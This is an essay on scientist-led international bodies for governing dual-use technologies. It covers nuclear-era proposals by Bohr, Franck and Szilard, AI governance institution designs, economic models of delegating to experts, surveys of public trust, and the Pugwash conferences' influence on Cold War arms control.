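# Scientist-led international bodies for governing transformative technologies

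## What makes an international body scientist-led

A scientist-led international body works across national borders, and people chosen for their scientific expertise make the judgments within its remit. They sit in a personal capacity, which means that they speak for themselves and take no instructions from a government or an employer. Most international organisations are instead intergovernmental, meaning that their members are states, which decide through delegates. A delegate, even one who is a physicist, votes as her government tells her to.

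Scientists have proposed bodies of this kind since the last years of the Second World War, starting with proposals for the atomic bomb. Bodies for climate, the ozone layer, drugs, whaling, fisheries and genetic engineering followed, and since 2023 researchers have proposed many for artificial intelligence (AI).

Many organisations are hybrids, with separate bodies for scientists and delegates. They differ in which body has the final say, meaning the power to make a decision that no other body can change before it takes effect. By that test, the term "scientist-led" often overstates the scientists' authority.

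### Technologies with two uses

Dangerous technologies are difficult for international bodies to govern because they are usually dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Uranium feeds power stations and bombs, and much of the work of preparing it is the same for both. An experiment that shows which mutations let a bird flu virus spread between mammals helps health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it also shows others how to make one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI systems that speed up the search for new drugs can also invent dangerous chemicals.

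A flat ban would also prohibit peaceful uses. Someone therefore has to specify which activities are dangerous, and at what scale, and update this whenever the technology changes. That takes technical knowledge which diplomats mostly lack, and this is the basic case for including scientists. This case alone supports only an advisory role, because a scientist can know how much uranium makes a bomb without knowing how much risk a country should accept for cheaper electricity.

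### Six powers and four questions

Bodies that go by the same label differ enormously in what they can do. It helps to separate six powers, running roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

- To meet. Scientists from rival countries talk unofficially and take what they learn home to their governments, as they have done at the Pugwash conferences since 1957.
- To restrain their own research. Scientists agree to hold off certain experiments or to keep certain results out of print. At Asilomar in California, in 1975, biologists agreed on limits for gene-splicing work.
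- To assess evidence. Scientists review existing research and set out what is known and how firmly, without doing new research of their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the famous case.
- To set rules. The body writes standards, quotas or lists of controlled substances that states must follow or have strong reasons to follow.
- To run facilities. The body itself operates a laboratory or a plant, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does.
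- To inspect and stop. Its staff enter other people's sites, check what goes on there, and can halt it.

The powers are only loosely ordered. CERN, for example, runs some of the largest machines in the world but can't stop anyone from doing anything. A body may also hold two or three of the powers at once.

How far scientists control the power they hold depends on who appoints them, who approves their text, who pays, and who can overrule them. A government that picks the members can pick agreeable ones. A government that approves the text can soften it, within limits. At the IPCC, according to Ho and colleagues, state representatives and scientists go through key documents line by line, but any amendment has to agree with the underlying scientific report. A funder can weaken a programme by withholding money, without disputing its findings. The power to overrule is the most direct of the four,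 since it can make the other three irrelevant.

### Bohr, Franck and Szilard

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the American-British atomic bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of the memoranda he wrote for the leaders of the two countries. In his memorandum of 3 July 1944 to President Roosevelt, he warned that a perpetual menace to human security might outweigh any temporary advantage the bomb gave. He proposed openness among the wartime allies, who would consult one another before the weapon was finished and each give up secrecy about their industry and military preparations in return for a common guarantee against surprise.

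A second memorandum, of 24 March 1945, proposed that government-appointed scientists help to work out the controls, and that "a standing expert committee" attached to an international security organisation follow new developments and recommend adjustments. The organisation would then judge on what conditions industry could use atomic energy. The experts would thus advise but not decide, and Bohr himself wrote that "the responsible statesmen alone" could know what was politically possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, groups Bohr's appeals with later plans for an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, such as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, published by the American government as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). In the passages he published, Bohr asked for much less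 than such a monopoly.

Roosevelt heard Bohr out in August 1944, but on 19 September he and Churchill rejected the suggestion of informing the world about the project. Their short note, now known as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) after the project's code name, also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

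The next attempt came from inside the Manhattan Project, at its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a briefing on 2 June 1945 about the government's plans set off a flurry of activity among staff. Nine days later, a committee of seven under James Franck finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report argued against an unannounced attack on Japan and for a demonstration in an uninhabited place, largely because a surprise attack would ruin the chance of an international agreement.

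The committee described two ways such an agreement could work. The simpler scheme rationed uranium ore. Resident agents of an international Control Board would monitor how much was mined, and each nation would get too little to separate the explosive isotope on a large scale. The committee admitted that this would also rule out nuclear power. The more ambitious scheme let nations produce as much as they liked while the controllers tracked every pound of uranium. This required more trust, and tracking would get harder once fissionable material could be used repeatedly to make more of it from thorium. To prevent stockpiling, nations might have to dilute the pure isotopes, so that anyone who wanted a bomb would first need two or three years to develop a way of purifying them again. Any attempt to impede the inspectors would count as withdrawing from the agreement.

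This is a fairly detailed sketch of the sixth power, inspection, considering that nobody had yet tested a bomb. The report contains almost nothing on the control questions, and it doesn't settle who would appoint the Board or who could overrule it. The scientists wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, and they left the design to statesmen and international lawyers. Even so, the project's authorities inked out some sentences in every copy, an episode Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

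One of the seven was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worried about this for longer than almost anyone. Before the bomb existed, he had urged physicists to keep their fission results secret. Hatz, citing an earlier study by Grace, reports that this had limited or ambiguous success at best. On 17 July 1945, he and 69 co-signers sent the president a plea for restraint, *A Petition to the President of the United States*. The American Institute of Physics remembered him in its magazine as "a kind of one-man lobby for peace", whose causes ranged from world government to rules for limited nuclear war. By 1960 editors had stopped listening to him, and *Listening to the Dolphins*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes him as responding that "if they cannot take it straight, they will get it in fiction."

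Szilard's (1961) short story *The Voice of the Dolphins* imagines a way round the Washington slogan that "scientists should be on tap but not on top". In the story, the American and Russian governments set up a joint biology institute in Vienna in 1963. Its staff announce that they have learned the language of dolphins and that dolphins are much cleverer than people. The institute patents a protein food made from algae, and within a few years the royalties exceed its government subsidies, so it can continue when Russia and America cancel all their joint contracts in 1970. It buys television stations and broadcasts a programme that sets out the possible solutions to each political problem and the price of each. In South America it pays agencies to bribe ministers into acting in the public interest. In the United States its foundation offers obstructive politicians a seat for life on an advisory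 board, at $200,000 a year. The board's advice binds the trustees only if it is unanimous, and its members never all agree.

In the later chapters of the book (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), the institute calls a conference on disarmament. It invites scientists who advise the American, Russian and Chinese governments, but nobody who makes policy. Official negotiations open about four months after the conference closes, and the resulting treaty stays close to what the Russian scientists had said in Vienna.

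Szilard said that the book was about "the stupidity of man", as Europhysics News (1998) recalls, and much of it is a joke. But the institution in it is carefully designed. Once the subsidies end, the scientists choose their own people, publish their own text and earn their own money, which gives them full control on three of the four questions. Szilard never gives them the authority to make decisions that bind states. The institute works through prestige, argument and a great deal of money, while governments sign the treaties. Near the end, he also hints that the dolphins may never have spoken, which would mean that the scientists had attributed their own opinions to the dolphins to get a hearing.

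### How the AI literature sorts its institutions

Writers on AI have mostly started instead by asking what jobs need doing. Ho and colleagues list eight. Four concern science and technology: doing safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

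"International Institutions for Advanced AI" groups the functions of international AI governance into four model institutions, each with existing counterparts. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, like the IPCC or the panel that studies ozone depletion. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check compliance, like the civil aviation organisation ICAO or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy AI systems and share them, much as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety work, as CERN pools physicists.

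These functions cover the last four of the six powers. The scheme has no separate category for unofficial meetings and voluntary research limits, presumably because nobody needs to found an institution for them. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that a governance organisation would have to oversee.

Classifying international bodies by function doesn't settle who makes their decisions. The paper's proposed Commission is intergovernmental, yet the paper calls for a "clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers with national interests to defend. It acknowledges that this would be hard to achieve. If states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, politics would be harder to keep out because AI has no settled discipline comparable to climate science. The Governance Organization's standards matter only to the extent that states adopt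 them.

Other classifications followed quickly. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposals into seven models, and its additions include one for stabilisation and emergency response. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* uses seven building blocks, including "red lines". A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), instead covers processes (consensus-building, standards, auditing, verification, incentives) and ends with a proposal that does specify who decides. A treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits above that threshold, with authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

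That is the strongest power on the list, and technical staff would hold it. But the safety institutes are largely government bodies, so their staff might not serve in a personal capacity. The tools for enforcement are also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. Experts could also disagree about where regulation should start, since the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations.

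### Who has the final say

The table includes both working bodies and proposals. One entry is the scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up by resolution. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) lists that resolution among recent UN measures.

| Body or proposal | Status | Main power | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
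| Pugwash conferences | Running | Meet | Nobody; they take no binding decisions |
| Asilomar conference | Held in 1975 | Restrain own research | The scientists, over their own laboratories, until official rules arrived |
| Expert committee in Bohr's memorandum | Proposed in 1945 | Assess | The international organisation it would advise |
| IPCC | Running | Assess | Governments, which approve the summaries line by line |
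| Ozone assessment panel | Running | Assess | The scientists on the text; treaty members on any controls |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Running | Assess | The panel on its text; states on any action |
| Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission | Running | Assess | The Commission's member governments |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Proposed in 2023 | Set rules | States, by adopting its standards or declining to |
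| CERN | Running | Run facilities | A council of member states' delegates |
| Acheson-Lilienthal agency | Proposed in 1946 | Run facilities | The agency, over the dangerous activities |
| IAEA | Running | Inspect | A board of member states |
| Network of AI safety institutes (Scholefield and colleagues) | Proposed in 2025 | Inspect and stop | The institutes |

Eight of the twelve bodies exist or have met. Asilomar is the only one of those eight in which scientists had the final say over what anyone did, and then only in their own laboratories. The ozone and AI panels control the wording of their reports, unlike the IPCC's authors, who don't control the wording of their summaries, but states can ignore what the panels say. The two bodies that could make binding decisions about other people's dangerous work are both proposals. Governments never created the agency proposed in 1946, and the network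 proposed in 2025 would depend on governments agreeing to give their institutes power over one another's companies.

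## When handing decisions to experts helps, and what it costs

Governments have kept the final say over most existing bodies, and it isn't obvious why they would ever give it up. Political scientists call it delegation when those with authority over a decision, usually governments, pass that authority to someone else. Advocates of delegating to scientists mostly cite knowledge, speed, longer time horizons and shared standards.

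Scientists' technical knowledge is a good reason to ask for their advice, but it is a reason to delegate decisions to them only if ministers' decisions would not fully reflect that advice.

Speed is a more direct reason to hand decisions to experts. Amending a treaty usually requires countries to ratify the change, which can take years, while a technical body can change a threshold at a single meeting. Handing over the decision saves less time if the scientists take years to agree.

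If scientists can plan further ahead than ministers, this has more to do with their terms of appointment than with science. Ministers face voters every few years, but a retired judge on a fixed ten-year term would be as free from electoral pressure as a scientist. A scientist who depends on grants or a company salary also has short-term worries.

Shared standards matter most between rivals. American and Chinese officials won't simply take each other's word about their countries' laboratories, but physicists from both countries measure uranium enrichment the same way and could check each other's results. Scientists who agree on the measurements may still disagree about how much risk to accept.

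### Advice and delegation in numbers

Economists have modeled the information lost when an expert can only advise. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed expert who reports to a decision-maker whose decision affects them both. They found that the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in, not the exact value. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked when the decision-maker would do better to let the expert decide.

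In the simplest version, a government has to set a number between 0 and 1, such as the strictness of a safety limit. The right value is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. An expert knows the right value, but the government doesn't. The government's loss is the square of the distance between the value it sets and the right one, so large errors are much worse than small ones. The expert always wants the limit to be stricter than the government does, by a fixed amount b, and the government knows this. She may want this because she worries more about accidents, not because she is corrupt.

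Without an expert, the government's best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the expert always sets the limit too high by b, so the loss is b².

Advice is harder to work out. If the government believed whatever number the expert gave, she would add b to the truth. The government would expect this and subtract b, so she would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. Rough statements can still be informative. If b = 0.1 and the expert can say only "low" or "high", the government picks the middle of whichever range she names. For her to be honest, the dividing line has to be 0.3, where she doesn't mind which word she uses. When the right value is exactly 0.3, she wants a limit of 0.4. "Low" would get her 0.15 and "high" would get her 0.65, which are both 0.25 away from 0.4. She prefers "low" when the right value is below 0.3 and "high" when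 it is above, so she has no reason to lie. The government's average loss is 0.031.

In general, let N be the number of ranges. The largest possible N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1, and the government's loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is what the government would lose if all the ranges were the same width. The second is the extra loss from unequal ranges, since each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it to keep the expert honest.

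| Expert's bias b | Ranges she can credibly report | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The advice column shows the best outcome advice can produce. There is always another possible outcome, in which the government ignores the expert and she says nothing useful. Even compared with advice at its best, delegation does better until b reaches about 0.289, the square root of 1/12. Advice becomes worthless earlier, at 0.25, so in this example any expert whose advice is worth having would help the government more by making the decision herself. For the general case, Dessein finds only that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to the government's own uncertainty.

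He also found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the government worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto has reason to shape her proposals to avoid it, so they reveal less of what she knows. This is a problem for a common compromise in international bodies, where scientists make proposals and governments can reject them.

Much depends on b, which real governments don't know. A government that delegates because it thinks b is 0.1, when it is 0.3, loses nine times as much as it expected. In AI, b may be large. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on how three governments consulted their citizens about AI, notes that experts often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate AI, and that many work for or have ties to its major suppliers.

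The model also leaves out expert error. If the expert sees the right value with some random error, this adds the same amount to the loss in both columns, so error alone doesn't favour advice over delegation. It does favour advice when the government has other sources that would let it catch the mistake. Disagreement between experts can also favour advice, because a government that hears from two experts with opposite biases can use each one's advice to check the other's, whereas one that delegates has to choose between them or give them a voting rule.

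The type of decision also matters. If the only question is whether to stop a project, an adviser can say "stop" whenever she would have stopped it herself. A government with no information of its own can only follow her or ignore her, and if it follows her, the outcome is the same as under delegation. The difference between advising and deciding could therefore be smaller than the table suggests for a body that inspects projects and stops them.

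The biggest omission for international bodies is that they have many principals, the economists' term for those who delegate. Suppose two states must accept one common limit, and one wants it 0.2 below the value a neutral expert would choose while the other wants it 0.2 above. If they settle on 0.5 without any expert, each loses about 0.123 on average. If they delegate to the neutral expert, each loses only 0.04. But if the expert shares the first state's aims, that state loses nothing and the other loses 0.16. That is worse for the second state than settling on 0.5, so it would be right to refuse. The two states could therefore fail to agree on delegation, even though both could gain a lot from it, because they can't agree on who appoints the expert.

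### Delegation as a promise

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that governments sometimes delegate because the expert's aims differ from their own, whereas Dessein's government delegates despite that difference. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he argued that a delegate should share the government's aims when the purpose is to save time and effort, but should have different aims when the purpose is to make a promise credible.

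Central banks are the usual example of when handing decisions to experts helps. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise once firms and unions have settled wages, because cutting interest rates before an election can lower unemployment for a while. Firms and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can make its promise believable by appointing a central banker who is more biased against inflation than it is, and whom it can't easily dismiss.

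A government in an arms race has a similar problem. It may sincerely promise to halt a dangerous line of research if its rivals do the same, but they can see that it would gain by carrying on in secret. The promise is easier to believe if the people deciding what must stop are outsiders who don't care which country wins.

How much it helps to hand a decision to experts depends on how hard it is to take the decision back. Britain's Parliament could end the Bank of England's control of interest rates with an ordinary law. Changing the European Central Bank's basic mandate takes a treaty amendment that every EU member has to ratify. Most international bodies have less protection than either, since a state can usually leave the treaty or stop cooperating.

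The political scientist Karen Alter drew a related distinction between agents and trustees in *Agents or Trustees?* (2008), an article about international courts. States control an agent by threatening to cut her budget, rewrite her mandate or replace her. They choose a trustee for her personal reputation or professional standards, and give her independent authority to use her best judgment on behalf of some beneficiary. Alter argued that such threats explain little about how international judges behave. Governments that dislike a ruling mostly have to persuade people that the judges got it wrong. A scientist who sat in a personal capacity on a body with the final say would be a trustee, while an IAEA inspector, whose findings go to a board of member states, is closer to an agent.

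The comparison with central banks is too encouraging, because anyone can check whether a central bank is meeting its main target by looking at published price figures. If a body is set up to prevent an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe and none occurs, the body may have prevented it, or the danger may have been small all along. Governments would therefore have trouble telling a good trustee from an overcautious one, and might never learn how large the trustee's b was.

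### Knowledge and the right to decide

The American political theorist Robert Dahl objected to delegation on democratic grounds, apart from whether it gives governments the results they want. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that decisions about these weapons had largely escaped democratic control, and that Americans had in practice accepted guardianship, a term he took from Plato for rule by a specially qualified minority. Guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of what is morally right, and the will to act on it. Nuclear specialists could claim only the technical knowledge, and each of them only in a narrow field. How many deaths to risk for the sake of deterrence is a moral question, which a physicist has no better claim to answer than a bus driver.

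Dahl accepted that voters may hand decisions to specialists, so long as they can take them back. Political scientists still make a similar distinction. Vittori and Paulis (2024), who study people who want experts to replace politicians, don't count independent bodies within a representative system as technocracy. Most existing scientist-led bodies easily pass Dahl's test, because governments can overrule or leave them. But Dahl's test conflicts with Majone's argument, because making a decision harder for a government to take back makes its promise more credible but less democratic. A body that is better able to resist a government that wants to cheat is therefore closer to guardianship.

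In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them any right to rule. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that any method of picking out the wise is open to reasonable objection, for instance that they might share a bias nobody has noticed. For an international body, a treaty partly answers this objection, because the members' authority would then come from the consent of states rather than from their expertise. But a treaty doesn't justify that authority to people whose state never signed, or whose government signed without asking them.

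Dahl and Estlund allow for a division of labour in which politicians settle values and scientists settle facts. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), the classic study of why that is hard to do, the science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Much of their work was what she called regulatory science, where officials need an answer before the research can give a firm one. A committee might have data on rats given huge doses of a chemical and have to estimate the risk to people exposed to traces of it. The data don't determine which curve to draw between the high and low doses, and a cautious choice can make the estimated risk many times higher.

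Scientists can estimate the chance that a project will end in disaster, but deciding whether to stop it also requires a value judgment about how bad a disaster would be compared with stopping a harmless project. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad, a governing body should stop any project with more than a 1% chance of disaster. If it would be only nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much worse a disaster would be.

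Governments could choose the cutoff and leave the estimate to scientists, and one UN drug treaty separates the political and scientific questions in roughly this way. This is a good answer to Dahl but a weaker one to Jasanoff. Politicians seldom want to announce how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one disaster, so they write phrases like "unacceptable risk" into the mandate, and the scientists have to supply the number. Scientists also make choices when they estimate the risk. If two defensible methods put the chance of disaster at 2% and 0.2%, and the government has set the cutoff at 1%, whoever picks the method decides whether the project goes ahead.

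In the cases Jasanoff studied, scientific advice worked best when advisers and officials negotiated the boundary between science and policy as they went along, rather than pretending it was fixed beforehand. Separating the two cleanly also doesn't make politicians heed the scientific findings, a claim that could be tested against the history of whaling and fishing quotas.

### Whether the public wants scientists to decide

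Estlund asks what people could reasonably accept. Surveys can show what they actually accept, but the large recent ones have no questions about an international body in which scientists have the final say.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. Its 71,922 respondents answered the same online questionnaire between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Respondents rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness to other views lowest, at 3.33. Only 21% disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, and about a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed.

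That favours scientists, but "more involved" could mean anything from giving evidence to casting the deciding vote. The questionnaire also defined scientists broadly enough to include economists and historians. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises research that treats all scientific occupations as the same, so a high score for scientists in general may not apply to nuclear physicists or AI researchers. There is some reason to doubt that it applies to dual-use fields in particular, because Cologna and colleagues found that people tended to think science gives military technology too much priority, and that those who thought so trusted scientists less.

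*People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) reports two studies in which people could choose a mix of decision-makers. They wanted politicians, citizens and experts all to take part. In the second study, the group they wanted to have the largest say varied. These findings fit a hybrid body better than one that scientists run alone.

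Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for tech companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. The order was the same in all three waves of its polling. Fathom is an American organisation that wants to build new institutions for governing AI, so it has a stake in the result. Trust in independent experts may not extend to foreign ones, and the figures don't show whether people had advisers or decision-makers in mind.

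Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) came closer to the question of control in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, which reports a survey of 2,000 American adults they ran for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, people most often chose "none of the above". Among the real options, multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships together drew more than half of the choices. Scientists weren't on the list. Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have been sure that they trusted none of the options.

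The best test of support for international rules is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. Overall, they favored international rules over national ones by only about a quarter of that. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference, so support was missing in the two countries whose cooperation an international body would need most. Support for international rules was stronger for AI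 in warfare than for AI in the workplace or in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test proposals that put experts in charge.

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with research institutes, tech firms and the European Union in between. A body that drew its members from research institutes would be neither public's first choice, but both would trust it much more than a body run by the rival government. The American result seems inconsistent with Fathom's 37% for elected officials. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since people may rate "your government" in a list of foreigners differently from "elected officials" in a list of experts. Wording could matter a good deal in this field, where survey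 results conflict. *Lost in Translation* cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which respondents preferred AI companies to regulate AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents leaned towards governments.

If scientists only advise, their influence depends on whether voters punish a government that ignores them. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) tested this in the United States and Britain with imaginary disease outbreaks in which a government considers a travel ban against World Health Organization guidance. They argue that the public often doesn't hear about such guidance unless an opposition party takes it up. Opposition criticism could reduce support for the ban, but not by much. An international panel that relies on public pressure would therefore need politicians in each country who find its advice useful, and even then could expect only modest help.

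## Unofficial meetings of scientists, from Pugwash to AI

Scientists who hold no office can also influence a government without the public's help, by talking privately to people its ministers trust. Political scientists call this track-two diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states. Participants attend as private individuals and agree not to reveal who said what. An American can then admit that a weapon works badly, or a Russian can admit that a demand for inspections is reasonable, without either government conceding anything. Participants can take good ideas home to officials they know, and both governments can disown the talks if they go badly.

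Unofficial meetings of scientists are better suited to conveying technical ideas than promises, because colleagues at home can check a calculation for themselves. If no minister listens to the participants, however brilliant they are, a private meeting will probably have less effect than an open letter, because nobody else hears about the meeting.

### The manifesto and the first meeting

British Pugwash (2025) dates the movement to 9 July 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Albert Einstein had signed it about a week before he died. The eleven signatories warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs could end the human race, and they urged scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils". Russell had sought signatories from both sides of the Cold War. The French Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld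 signed, but no Soviet scientist did.

In July 1957, after two years of planning, 22 scientists from ten countries met at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist who came from the village, lent them his house there and paid their expenses. Eaton was openly friendly to Moscow and received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and some American participants came to see his money as a liability. The scientists talked in private, as individuals, and published a general statement at the end. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had resigned from the Manhattan Project, did much of the organising and ran the conferences until 1973. Leo Szilard also attended. The disarmament conference in his story "The Voice of the Dolphins", which has government advisers but no policymakers, looks a lot like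 the ones he had been attending.

Strictly speaking, the Soviet participants didn't attend in a personal capacity. Alexander Topchiev, who led them, was a senior officer of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Soviet scientists couldn't travel to such a meeting without the Party's approval. They were therefore a poor guide to independent Soviet opinion, but they were useful because whatever they heard was likely to reach the leadership. The Americans had more freedom but, at first, less access to their own leaders. Their access improved in late 1960, when Pugwash met in Moscow and the American group included Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

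### Sealed boxes, missile defences and Vietnam

By 1962, negotiations for a nuclear test ban were stuck on underground explosions. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The 1958 Conference of Experts had recommended staffed monitoring posts, but Moscow regarded them as an opening for spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet participants proposed automatic seismic stations in sealed "black boxes". The host country would install the boxes and periodically return them to an international commission, which would check the seals and read the records. No foreigners would have to live at the sites, and a host that tampered with a box would risk leaving evidence.

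Soviet negotiators quickly took up the proposal in Geneva in December, and on the 19th Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted more of both. The Americans later came down from eight or ten inspections to seven, but Khrushchev wouldn't go above three. The treaty the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. Nobody installed the boxes, and American scientists didn't get seismic stations onto Soviet soil until 1986.

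The argument about missile defence took much longer to gain acceptance. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack only if 200 of its missiles would reach their targets. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 400. The rival now faces twice as many missiles and has never used its defence in a war, so it builds more missiles of its own, and both sides have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

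Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper arguing against missile defences at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Most of their Soviet listeners were unconvinced, because a weapon that protected cities seemed plainly good to them and Moscow was building one. The debate continued among many of the same people in a smaller Soviet-American study group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty had organised. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in June 1967, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Formal talks on strategic arms opened in 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site.

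At a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, participants looked for a way to get the United States and North Vietnam talking, an effort that had little to do with science. They included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the State Department, and the French microbiologist Herbert Marcovitch. Marcovitch knew Raymond Aubrac, a former Resistance leader who had hosted Ho Chi Minh at his house in 1946. The two Frenchmen flew to Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, and Kissinger passed their report to Washington. In August he asked them to bring Hanoi an American offer to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly.

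American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily while the message was on its way. The North Vietnamese refused the Frenchmen new visas, dealt with them only through a diplomat in Paris, and let the exchange lapse in October. By then President Johnson had made much the same offer publicly in a speech in San Antonio. Formal talks began in May 1968, after he cut back the bombing on his own initiative.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

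Two political scientists give networks like these a large share of the credit for arms control. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced the idea that rivals could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons to a group of American scientists and strategists around 1960. In his account, they first persuaded their own government, and the idea then spread to Soviet experts through official negotiation and meetings such as Pugwash. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to study the same contacts from the Soviet side. He found that outsiders had more difficulty reaching a centralised state, but that policy could change quickly once they had persuaded someone at the top. In Washington, by his account, almost anyone could get a hearing, but Congress or the Pentagon could then block the result.

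Historians who have since studied the archives are more cautious. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018), Alison Kraft, Holger Nehring and Carola Sachse describe an organisation whose national groups had very different relations with their governments, and which governments in both blocs watched and tried to use. The British Foreign Office first suspected that Pugwash was a Communist front and later tried to influence who attended. If the Party chose the Soviet delegates and approved their positions, a Soviet scientist who seemed to change his mind at a conference may have been reporting a decision already made in Moscow.

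Pugwash's influence is easiest to trace with the black boxes, since a proposal from September appeared in the Soviet leader's own letter in December. Even so, the scientists may have contributed less than this suggests, because an American government panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner had already suggested unmanned seismic stations in 1959. Pugwash probably added a version that Soviet scientists had helped to write and could defend at home.

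The ABM Treaty was a large result, but its cause is much harder to isolate. Soviet opinion moved towards the American argument after years of meetings, as Adler and Evangelista would predict, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change course. Their Moscow system was expensive and performed poorly. In 1969 the US Senate kept funding for the American system by a single vote, so a treaty would restrain a competitor with better technology. Soviet leaders had also heard the argument directly from McNamara and could read it in American magazines. Participants' later recollections don't settle the matter, because people who spent years in such meetings would like to think the meetings worked. I would claim only that the meetings probably made the argument familiar to Soviet experts sooner, so negotiators had less to explain.

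The Vietnam channel shows the limits of access to decision-makers. Messages reached them on both sides within weeks, but the war continued because the two governments wanted different things.

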